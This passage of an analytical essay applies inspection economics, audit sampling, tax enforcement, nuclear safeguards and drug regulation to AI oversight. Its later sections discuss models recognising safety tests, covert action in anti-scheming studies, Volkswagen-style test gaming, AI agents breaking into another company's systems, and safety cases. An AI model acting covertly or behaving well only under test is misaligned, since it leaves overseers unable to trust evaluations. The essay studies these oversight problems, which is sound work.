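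Suppose a contractor saves £100 on each job by skipping a safety step. An inspector visits 5 per cent of jobs at random and spots a skipped step 80 per cent of the time. The contractor's chance of getting caught is 0.05 × 0.8 = 4 per cent, so the penalty has to be at least £100 / 0.04 = £2,500 to cancel the expected gain. In general, cheating doesn't pay if the inspection rate times the detection rate times the penalty is at least as large as the gain.

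A cleverer contractor might hide skipped steps so well that an inspection finds only 8 per cent of them. His chance of getting caught is then 0.4 per cent, and the penalty has to rise to £25,000 to deter him. Alternatively, the inspector could keep the £2,500 penalty and visit half of all jobs. If detection fell to 2 per cent, even visiting every job would not deter him at that penalty.

Only one of the three numbers depends directly on the inspector's wits. A lottery can choose the jobs, as long as the contractor can't predict or rig the draw, and the law sets the penalty. The formula therefore gives a rough price for a capability gap, since a tenfold fall in detection requires ten times the inspections or ten times the penalty. (A fine also has no further effect once it exceeds what the actor can pay.)

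The inspector doesn't know the detection rate. Suppose he visits 1,000 jobs and finds eight skipped steps. He would expect that result if 1 per cent of contractors cheated and he caught 80 per cent of them, or if 10 per cent cheated and he caught 8 per cent. He can't tell from his own records which is the case.

Inspections cost much more than fines, so in theory the cheapest policy is to inspect rarely and punish very heavily. But people who enjoy risk respond more to a likely penalty than to a severe one, and some of those punished will be innocent. Becker weighed the harm of crime against the cost of fighting it and concluded that the best policy leaves some crime in place, as Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*. That is sensible for shoplifting, but not for a harm that society must prevent every time.

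### What a sample can find

If 1 per cent of a firm's invoices are false, a random sample of 300 will include at least one false invoice about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). That probability is practically the same whether the firm has 100,000 invoices or 100 million, so random sampling works very well for a small auditor checking a large actor.

The auditor still has to recognise a false invoice when she sees one. If she recognises only 8 per cent of them, her chance of catching any in the sample drops from 95 per cent to about 21 per cent.

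If one invoice in a set of a million is false, a sample of 300 has a 0.03 per cent chance of including it. An auditor would have to check 950,000 invoices to have a 95 per cent chance. Sampling is therefore good at catching someone who cheats a little all the time, such as a factory that pollutes every week, but nearly useless against someone who cheats once. An actor who understands this will wait for a single act that is worth the risk.

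Auditors can sometimes get round the problem by sampling pounds instead of invoices. They might pick 300 pounds at random from the total in the accounts and check the invoice each pound belongs to. A false invoice that makes up 2 per cent of the total value will then be in the sample 99.8 per cent of the time. This works only if the harm is roughly proportional to some figure in the records. A planted flaw in a million lines of code takes up no more space than a harmless line, so weighting the sample by size doesn't help.

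### Roads in Java and factories in Gujarat

Two field experiments tested the parts of Becker's condition separately. Olken (2007, *Monitoring Corruption*) studied more than 600 village road projects in East and Central Java, Indonesia (J-PAL, *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*). Some villages faced the usual 4 per cent chance of a government audit, while others learned that an audit was certain. Independent engineers estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken counted the difference between that and the official cost as missing money.

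Making audits certain reduced missing expenditures by 8 percentage points. This is a large effect, but much smaller than a 25-fold increase in the audit rate might suggest. Money still went missing from roads that officials knew would be audited, probably because an audit deters theft only as far as auditors can prove it and somebody then punishes it.

Olken also tried encouraging villagers to monitor the projects, which made little difference on average. Villagers could see the road every day, but that didn't tell them how much gravel someone had billed for. Each villager also had little to gain personally from confronting the officials.

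The factory experiment concerned the auditors themselves. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The rules already capped each audit team at 15 plants, made auditors change clients after three years, and threatened to revoke the licences of dishonest ones. Yet the market price of an audit was often below the cost of taking the readings. Auditors and plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly $200 to $300 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

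The experiment covered 473 plants. For a random half, the researchers and the state regulator changed the arrangement in four ways:

- A lottery assigned each plant an auditor, whom it had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the real cost of the work.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
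- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate the repeat visits showed them to be.

Under the old arrangement, 29 per cent of readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new arrangement reduced false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so accurate reports put those plants at the greatest risk.

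Some auditors worked for plants in both halves at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new arrangement. So the improvement did not depend on finding abler or more honest people. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. The result also depends on the agency that did the repeat visits, and the design included no similar check on its work.

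### Records in someone else's hands

Auditors can catch cheating more easily when it leaves a contradiction. In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk records every transaction twice, once for where the value came from and once for where it went, and the two totals must match. Suppose a shop manager sells a bicycle for £500 and pockets the cash. If he records neither entry, the books still balance, but the stock list includes a bicycle that isn't in the shop. He could record it as stolen, but that excuse becomes less believable if he uses it repeatedly.

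A more intelligent manager would be better at keeping a large false story consistent, because that is partly an intellectual task. The books constrain him most where they must match a record he can't write in, such as the bank's own. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard collapsed after two banks in the Philippines denied holding the accounts in which it had claimed to keep €1.9 billion. The company's books had balanced, and its auditor had accepted documents about the money that came through parties other than the banks.

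Tax authorities use the same idea when they make employers report wages and banks report interest. A computer can compare the employer's figure with the employee's without any insight into either person. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) reproduces US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates of how much income goes unreported, grouped by how much information the IRS receives about it from third parties.

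| What the IRS learns from others | Examples | Share unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | Sole traders' profits, rents | 63% |
| Some | Partnership income, capital gains | 19% |
| A substantial amount | Interest, dividends | 7% |
| A substantial amount, with tax withheld | Wages | 1% |

These groups also differ in other ways. Sole traders often handle cash, and perhaps people who dislike rules are more likely to become sole traders. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, have better evidence from Denmark. They drew a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, and the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and left the other half unaudited. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly selected people in both groups.

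The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party had reported, and a good deal on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Earlier audits and threatening letters made people declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties. This fits the view that most Danes were honest about their wages because they could not lie about them, so the threat of an audit added nothing. Kleven and colleagues did not randomise which income third parties reported, so the comparison between kinds of income is weaker evidence than the response to the letters.

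A third-party record works only if the taxpayer doesn't control the third party. An employer has a reason to report wages, because it deducts them from its taxable profits. In the United States, owners of partnerships and certain private companies also receive a form from the business stating their share of its income. But an owner who runs the business may decide what the form says, so the form isn't always an independent record.

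### The honest rich

The IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers to measure how much tax people evade. Guyton and colleagues combined its audits for 2006 to 2013, which covered 105,167 people, including 12,003 in the top 1 per cent by income. Auditors found that people across most of the income distribution failed to report 4 to 5 per cent of their true income. For the top 0.01 per cent, they found only 0.6 per cent, which at face value means that the richest people underreported the smallest share of their income.

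Like the inspector who found eight skipped steps, the IRS could not tell honesty from skill. Guyton and colleagues therefore looked for evidence outside the random audits, starting with ordinary IRS audits, which target people the agency already suspects. These covered about 17 per cent of the top 0.01 per cent each year. Even if everyone else in that group paid in full, the unpaid tax these audits found was at least 1.2 per cent of what the group owed, while the estimate from the random audits was less than 0.05 per cent.

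Guyton and colleagues' other evidence came from an American crackdown on offshore accounts, which began in 2008. Prosecutors took legal action against foreign banks, and some of the banks handed over their customers' records. The IRS also let people who came forward pay a penalty and avoid prosecution. The researchers matched people who had disclosed accounts with records of the earlier random audits.

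They found 187 people whom the IRS had randomly audited before they first disclosed an offshore account in 2009 to 2011. Auditors had flagged a problem with foreign accounts for fewer than five of them. This overstates the failure, because auditors weren't specifically looking for such problems before tax year 2009. A fairer test is the 98 people who later joined the disclosure programme and whose foreign-account reporting an auditor had examined. Auditors again flagged fewer than five, a detection rate of at most about 4 per cent, which is half the rate for the clever contractor.

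Both samples are small, and people already caught by a random audit would not be among those who disclosed later, which makes the audits look worse than they were. Guyton and colleagues therefore also compared the full random sample with their lists of people who had disclosed accounts. Nearly 7 per cent of the top 0.01 per cent were on those lists, far more than the audits implied.

Private businesses hid even more. Auditors who examined an owner's personal return usually didn't check whether the business had reported its income properly. A small set of random audits of the businesses themselves found about 20 per cent of net income unreported, five times as much as the personal audits had found. Among the very highest earners, up to half of taxable income was not fully examined.

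Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which taxpayers can pay a fixed cost to become harder to detect. Suppose a set of shell companies costs £50,000 and cuts the expected penalty from 40p to 4p for each pound of tax evaded. It pays for itself once someone evades more than about £139,000, so only the rich buy it. Frequent audits make this concealment more attractive, and the IRS audited top earners far more often than anyone else. Audits may therefore push sophisticated evaders towards better concealment instead of honesty.

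They stress that the failure came from the audit procedures of those years and isn't inherent in random auditing. I would qualify that, because the crackdown succeeded by getting the banks' records, and within three years first-time filers disclosed $124 billion held offshore. An auditor who reads a taxpayer's own papers more carefully still sees only what the taxpayer chose to show. Since then, by the same account, private businesses have become more important at the top and the IRS has audited them much less.

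### Weighing plutonium

Bank records can be forged or withheld, but physical material can't disappear. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses this fact to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. For each plant and period, the operator adds what came in to the opening stock, then subtracts what went out and the closing stock. The remainder is the material unaccounted for, which should be zero apart from measurement error. Inspectors re-measure a random selection of items and use seals and cameras to confirm that nothing moved between visits.

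The IAEA judges losses against a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In a store of sealed fuel rods, inspectors can count the items. Detecting a loss is much harder in a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium, because inspectors have to estimate how much is in the tanks and pipes.

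A large plant might handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA has long assumed a measurement uncertainty of about 1 per cent for such plants, which comes to 80 kg, enough for ten bombs by its measure (ten "significant quantities"). For inspectors to detect a loss 95 per cent of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the uncertainty, or 264 kg, enough for 33 bombs.

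Balancing the accounts every month reduces the smallest detectable loss to about 22 kg on the same assumptions, because each month's throughput is about 667 kg. But this is still nearly three significant quantities, and an instrument that always reads slightly high produces an error that doesn't average out over the year. In 2005 staff at the THORP plant at Sellafield in England found that a broken pipe had leaked liquid containing about 160 kg of plutonium into a sealed chamber. The accounts had eventually shown a discrepancy, but the leak had probably been going on for months.

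An accurate material balance will show that plutonium is missing, however intelligent the actor who took it. But a clever actor can learn the size of the measurement error and take slightly less than that. The IAEA therefore adds cameras, seals and resident inspectors, so the outcome again depends partly on whether the actor can hide the theft better than the inspectors can detect it.

### When the actor recognises the inspection

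Behaviour is harder to inspect than a finished road, because the actor can behave well just for the inspection. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run their pollution controls fully only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

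Deterring a contractor takes a larger penalty if he can tell when an inspection is coming, even if the inspector detects cheating just as well. The contractor from before has 5 per cent of his jobs inspected, with 80 per cent detection. If he recognises 90 per cent of inspections, wrongly suspects one in 10 ordinary jobs, and cheats whenever he suspects nothing, then out of 1,000 jobs he cheats on five of the 50 inspected ones and 855 of the others. The inspector catches four of those 860 cheats, so the penalty has to be £21,500 instead of £2,500. The inspector's records would also show cheating on 8 per cent of inspected jobs, when the true rate across all jobs is 86 per cent.

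AI developers face this problem when they test their models for dangerous behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained models to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. Covert action here means deliberately hiding or distorting information that matters to the task. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert action by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

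But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models acted covertly less often if it treated the situation as a test and more often if it didn't. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

Other research is more mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that models that mention being tested often behave more safely, but that adding or removing such remarks has had at most small effects on the answers of some openly available models. Experiments that changed models' internal sense of being tested shifted their behaviour by different amounts, and sometimes in opposite directions. The effect seems real in some models, but nobody has a reliable figure for its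 size in general.

Evidence that models can recognise tests is stronger. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. If that continues, a more capable actor will be harder to inspect for this reason alone.

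Li and colleagues asked models to identify tests rather than observing whether they did so unprompted, and did not measure whether models act on what they recognise. They treat their results as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, assuming that the models answered honestly. Nobody has tested that assumption, and a model trying to appear unaware would have a reason to answer badly.

A tester could read a model's output for signs that it suspects a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 seldom expressed certainty that it was in a safety test. This is only mildly reassuring. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six openly available models and found that each one's internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary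 ones at some layer. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers gave no sign that the model recognised a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. The paper also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

One remedy is to make tests look like real work, for example by taking a genuine conversation, deleting the last answer and having the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that this left clues, because the style of the model that had written the conversation still affected the verdict even after they replaced the last nine messages. Testers can also examine behaviour in real use, as the Volkswagen researchers did, but they then find out about a harmful act only after it has happened.

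### Auditing the developer

Auditors can examine either an AI system's behavior or the conduct of the company that built it. In a company audit, they check whether staff ran the tests they promised, recorded the results accurately, and restricted access to a risky model until someone had approved it. Illinois's SB 315, an audit law for AI developers, is a current example of this second approach.

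The capability gap is much narrower in a company audit, because auditors and employees are people of similar ability. Companies also leave records that they don't fully control. A developer that claims to have spent a month testing a model should have computing bills for that month, and a former employee can contradict a report. Based on the Gujarat experiment, legislators should expect some results to land just below the limit if such laws let developers choose and pay their own auditors. Assigning auditors by lottery, paying them from a central fund and making surprise repeat visits are cheap ways to prevent this.

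But a company audit can't find what the company failed to find. If a model behaves well because it recognises its developer's tests, honest staff will record a good result and honest auditors will confirm that they recorded it correctly. As developers hand more of their work to their own models, including running tests and writing up the results, auditors will increasingly be reading records that those models produced.

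## Putting the burden of proof on the stronger party

If an auditor finds nothing wrong, the firm carries on as before, so a skilled cheat only has to keep the auditor ignorant. Some checks instead forbid the actor to go ahead until it has shown that doing so is acceptable. Keeping the checker ignorant then hurts the actor, because a checker who isn't convinced will refuse.

Suppose a tenant who is a structural engineer wants to knock down an inside wall, and the landlord knows nothing about buildings. If the lease allows the work unless the landlord can show that the wall holds up the floor above, the landlord won't be able to stop it. If the lease forbids the work until a surveyor has accepted the tenant's calculations, the tenant has to explain them, and equations that nobody can follow won't help him. But the surveyor still has to spot calculations that look right but are wrong.

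### Who has to prove it, and how firmly

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question. The standard of proof is how sure the judge must be. In most civil cases in English and American courts, a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. *Economics of Evidence and Proof* also explains the burden of production, which determines which side must present evidence on a particular fact.

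Hay and Spier (1997) use the term in that sense in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*. They imagine a negligence lawsuit in which a videotape, which everyone accepts as authentic, shows what happened. Both sides know what is on the tape, but the court doesn't. If everyone expects the defendant to lose when nobody plays it, a defendant who took care will play it. A court that sees no tape can therefore conclude that he was negligent, whether it needs to be 1 per cent sure or 99 per cent sure.

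Hay and Spier then ask which side should carry the burden to keep litigation costs down. In their model, the side with the burden produces the evidence only when it helps their case, and the other side never produces any. Suppose 10 per cent of defendants were negligent, and producing the evidence costs the plaintiff £15,000 and the defendant £10,000. Putting the burden on the plaintiff costs an average of £1,500 per case (10 per cent of £15,000), while putting it on the defendant costs £9,000 (90 per cent of £10,000). This is roughly why plaintiffs usually carry the burden.

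The answer changes if the evidence already points to negligence. Suppose a surgeon has left an instrument inside a patient, and careless surgeons are 100 times as likely to do that as careful ones. The chance of negligence rises from 10 to about 92 per cent. Putting the burden on the plaintiff now costs about £13,800, while putting it on the defendant costs about £830, so the surgeon should have to explain. Courts do shift the burden in such cases, and they also shift it to whoever can get the evidence easily. In the US Tax Court the taxpayer usually has to prove his case because he knows his own finances, and a debtor who claims to have paid has to prove it because he can produce a receipt.

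The model doesn't cover cases where one side is far more capable than the other. Hay and Spier assume that both sides know what the evidence contains, and that if one side shows only the favourable parts, the other will supply the rest. A far cleverer actor could present evidence selectively without its opponent noticing that anything was left out.

*A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico, 2008) seems to count against putting the burden of proof on the stronger party. It treats lawsuits as a way of influencing how people behave beforehand, and finds that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, that party has the strongest incentive to behave well if the other party bears the burden. This is plausible for a road accident, where the victim can collect evidence against the driver. It is much less helpful when the other party cannot collect or understand the evidence.

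Kaplow (2011) argues in *Burden of Proof* that courts should set the standard of proof by weighing its consequences. Accepting weaker evidence against defendants deters more harm but also discourages harmless activities, because people fear mistaken judgments. The best threshold depends on the size of these two effects, and Kaplow finds that it has almost nothing to do with whether a claim is more likely than not.

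The calculation is simpler for permissions. If a safe project brings a benefit *B* and an unsafe one does harm *H*, approval is worthwhile when the chance that the project is safe exceeds *H*/(*H* + *B*). For a footbridge worth £1 million whose collapse would cost £99 million, that threshold is 99 per cent. If the harm is a million times the benefit, the threshold is 99.9999 per cent, and few kinds of evidence can justify that much confidence.

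### Why silence can count as a confession

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a buyer can sometimes learn everything a seller knows by assuming the worst. Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each seller has a certificate stating his car's exact quality, which he can show or withhold, and buyers pay what they think a car is worth.

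If nobody shows a certificate, buyers assume the average, 50. Sellers whose cars are better than 50 then gain by showing theirs. The remaining cars average 25, so sellers above 25 show theirs too, which brings the average of the rest down to 12.5. After ten rounds, buyers value a silent seller's car at less than 0.05. Eventually they assume that any silent seller has the worst car on the market. The buyer doesn't need to know anything about cars, and the seller's intelligence doesn't help him, because buyers treat all silent sellers the same way.

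The result depends on buyers being able to check the certificate and sellers being unable to forge it. If sellers can forge certificates, every car will have one for 100, and buyers will learn nothing from them.

Buyers must also know that the seller has a certificate. Suppose half of the sellers never had an inspection, and buyers can't tell which half. A seller with a bad result can then keep quiet and look the same as one who was never inspected. The process stops at about 41. Sellers with lower figures keep quiet, and buyers value a silent seller's car at about 41, so a seller whose car rates 5 gets about eight times what it is worth.

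The cost of showing a certificate also keeps some sellers silent. If it is equivalent to 5 points, sellers with cars below 10 show nothing, and buyers pay 5 for those cars. The argument also assumes that a better certificate brings a better price. A seller may do better to reveal less to a single powerful buyer who would use the information to drive a harder bargain.

Most sellers can choose which numbers to show. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows one model with a lower lifetime cost, counting both purchase and fuel. Even if the chart is accurate, the buyer would have to wonder which other charts the salesman could have drawn, and a cleverer salesman could draw more of them.

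People also don't assume the worst about withheld information as readily as the theory requires. In an experiment reported in Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), players who received no figure guessed too high, so players with low figures gained by hiding them. A regulator can avoid this mistake with a rule that treats a missing result as a failed one.

### From application to medicine

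A 1938 US law let a company sell a new drug if the government hadn't objected within 60 days of the application. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the safety evidence was thin and kept asking for more. Each request restarted the 60-day period. She didn't know that the drug caused severe birth defects, which doctors established in late 1961. By then it had harmed thousands of children abroad but few in the United States.

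Kelsey had to keep inventing reasons to delay, because if she had done nothing the drug would have gone on sale. In 1962 Congress changed the default. A drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it, and the company has to show that it works as well as that it is safe. An application goes roughly as follows:

1. The company tests the drug on animals and tells the FDA that it wants to test it on people. The agency has 30 days to object. The default at this stage is still yes, but few people are at risk and doctors watch them closely.
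2. Small trials look for a tolerable dose and for signs of benefit. They usually involve a few dozen people at first and then a few hundred.
3. In the main trials, which can include thousands of patients, a lottery decides who gets the drug and who gets a placebo or an existing treatment. The company writes down in advance which outcome will count, and often agrees the design with the FDA.
4. The company submits its results, including failed trials and records of individual patients. FDA statisticians rerun the analysis, and inspectors visit some of the clinics and factories.
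5. Usually within about a year, the FDA approves the drug for a stated use or sends a letter listing what is missing.

The FDA has traditionally asked for two convincing main trials. At the usual threshold, a useless drug has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of looking better than a placebo by luck in one trial, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in both. The agency has often accepted a single trial backed by other evidence, and approval then depends more on that evidence.

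Those odds come from the lottery, and they are the same however clever the company is. FDA staff don't need to understand why a drug works, and the agency has approved many drugs whose mechanism was unknown. But they must be able to spot a badly chosen outcome or a comparison with too low a dose of the rival drug. They also need to know about every trial, because a company that secretly ran 100 trials of a useless drug could expect two or three to succeed by luck.

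### The trials doctors didn't see

The FDA knew about the trials that companies had run to support their applications, but doctors who relied on journals often did not. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared FDA records with journal articles for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, which the agency had judged negative or doubtful, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and three were reported accurately.

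A doctor reading the journals would have found that 94 per cent of the trials were positive, while the FDA counted 51 per cent as positive. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did, though the full set still showed a benefit. Doctors could not hold a missing trial against a company if they didn't know it had taken place, just as buyers can't hold a missing inspection report against a seller if they don't know there was an inspection.

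Trial registration addresses this by making researchers announce a trial and its main outcome before they have results. Leading medical journals began requiring registration in 2005, and a 2007 US law extended the requirement and added a duty to report results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large trials of heart treatments funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. From 2000, when researchers began to register such trials, only 2 of 25 did.

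The most likely explanation is that researchers could no longer search their data for an outcome that had improved and call it the main one. Better ordinary care may also have made further gains harder to find, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Registration had less effect on whether results were reported at all. DeVito and colleagues (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were required to report results under the 2007 law and found that 41 per cent had reported on time and 64 per cent had reported at all. Missing results count against a trial's sponsor only if someone checks the register and acts on the gaps, and the government had not yet fined anyone.

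### When passing a test stops meaning much

A drug acts the same whether or not it is in a trial, so the chance that a useless drug passes a randomised trial is small and known. In this respect, a randomised trial resembles the sound mathematical checks described earlier. But an AI system or a person may behave differently during a test, and then nobody knows how often a bad one passes.

Suppose a regulator tests 100 safe and 100 unsafe AI systems, and 95 of the safe ones pass. A pass is stronger evidence of safety when fewer of the unsafe systems also pass.

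| Unsafe systems that pass | All systems that pass | Chance that a system that passed is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 100 | 95% |
| 50 of 100 | 145 | 66% |
| 95 of 100 | 190 | 50% |

If unsafe systems pass as often as safe ones, the regulator learns nothing from a pass, since she would have put the chance that a system was safe at 50 per cent without any test. Safe systems perform equally well in every row, and the regulator sees little except a higher pass rate, which she might mistake for good news.

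More tests help if unsafe systems pass by luck. If an unsafe system has an even chance of passing each test, only about one in 1,000 will pass ten in a row. But suppose there are 100 safe and 100 unsafe systems, and half of the unsafe ones recognise tests and always pass, while the others always fail. After ten tests, 50 unsafe systems will still have a perfect record. If a safe system has a 5 per cent chance of failing each test, only about 60 of the 100 safe ones will have passed all ten. A system with a perfect record then has a 55 per cent chance of being safe, which is lower than the 66 per cent chance after a single pass.

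The regulator can try to measure how often unsafe systems pass by planting faults in some systems and checking whether the test finds them. This is worth doing, but it covers only faults that people thought of, in systems that people could build to order. More capable systems that hide faults of their own could pass much more often.

Rejecting by default still protects her from approving a system on worthless evidence, as long as she realises it is worthless. If she does, and no better evidence is available, the burden of proof becomes a ban, which would stop the 100 safe systems along with the 100 unsafe ones.

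### The price of saying no

Bans on good things do a lot of harm that is easy to overlook. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, an unnecessary two-year delay in approving it leads to 2,000 deaths. Nobody can identify the people who died because of the delay, whereas the victims of a harmful drug can be identified and can sue. This gives regulators a reason to be too strict. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and had cost patients more than it saved them. His critics replied that other causes explained part of the fall, which had also occurred in other countries.

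Pressure grows once the people waiting can organise. In October 1988 AIDS activists besieged the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to treatments. In 1992 the agency formally allowed accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on a stand-in measure, such as a count of immune cells, and confirm the benefit later. This was reasonable for people who would otherwise have died within a year or two.

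The same route later allowed approval on weaker evidence. In 2021 the FDA used it to approve aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because the drug removed a protein from the brain. Ten of the agency's eleven outside advisers had voted that the main supporting trial did not show that the drug worked, and the eleventh was undecided. The manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024. The company had won approval without outwitting the FDA's statisticians, whose own review had been unfavourable. Desperate patients supported it, and officials were able to relax the standard.

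Commercial rivalry has a similar effect on AI developers. In August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. The stricter security rules caused significant research costs and delays, and the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing it covered.

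OpenAI's leaders wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, that a further pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". They proposed shared standards requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Shared standards would remove the competitive disadvantage of caution, but developers would still lose the benefits of a useful system they left idle, and that loss would grow with the system's capabilities.

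### Safety cases

Engineers have a developed form of this check called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and other industries have since adopted them. For example, an operator claiming that it can always shut down a reactor might argue that the reactor has two independent shutdown systems, either of which is enough, and support this with test records for each and an analysis of what could disable both. A reviewer who could not have designed the reactor can still ask whether one flood would reach both systems.

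AI developers have begun to borrow the method. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, released on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star". It conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

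The guidelines cover the model's training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set levels of recognition that block further progress. They should also store records of the model's actions where nobody can alter them. Both measures help keep the evidence reliable. A model that could edit its own records, for example, could fake the evidence that it is safe.

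A summary on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI would judge a case. Another member of the team writes a dissent that looks for holes, and the training team has to answer it. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Giving each reviewer a veto strengthens the default against running, because a case has to convince all three. If each reviewer independently accepted a bad case 30 per cent of the time, all three would accept it less than 3 per cent of the time. Their errors probably aren't independent, since they read the same evidence and work for the same company.

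In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineering specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) had already complained that safety cases for frontier AI mostly try to show, just before release, that developers have looked for dangerous behaviour and not found it. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in testing. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it.

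Without that reasoning, they warn, safety cases can become "paper safety", where a document serves only to approve a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had objected that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks, from the start of development until the system is retired.

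They are right about the aircraft, but their remedy is harder to apply to AI. An engineer can calculate the load at which a wing will break because she understands the metal. Nobody can yet work out a large model's behaviour from how it was trained, so a safety case for one has to rely heavily on tests, and tests become less useful as models get better at recognising them. Arguments about containment and monitoring are less affected, since they can hold even if the model has harmful goals.

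OpenAI's September guidelines partly address the complaint about timing because they apply during training, but they cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before it is released to the public. The company also acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases.

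In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He was uneasy about how much they rely on listing risks. A list can include only the risks that someone thought of. He also wanted a blocked or abandoned attempt at misconduct to count as an incident, which seems right, since a failed attempt still shows what the system would try to do.

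Mowshowitz also quoted the security researcher Sean Heelan, who complained that OpenAI assumes training must go ahead and then tries to minimize incidents. Heelan thought other people were entitled to expect a company to train such models only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with anyone else's systems. If a company can't both give that guarantee and train well, he considered that the company's problem.

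OpenAI also decides for itself whether its models are safe enough to release. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with a high level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, with oversight from a committee of the board. The people who know most about the model therefore bear the burden of proof, but the people who decide whether they have met it lose money by refusing a release.

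Outsiders could take over that role only if they had evidence they could check. OpenAI has suggested basing capability thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published its own models' scores. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, reports that the scores come from the company's internal code and that nobody outside can verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay below a threshold on paper while its model became much more capable.

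## Setting advocates against each other

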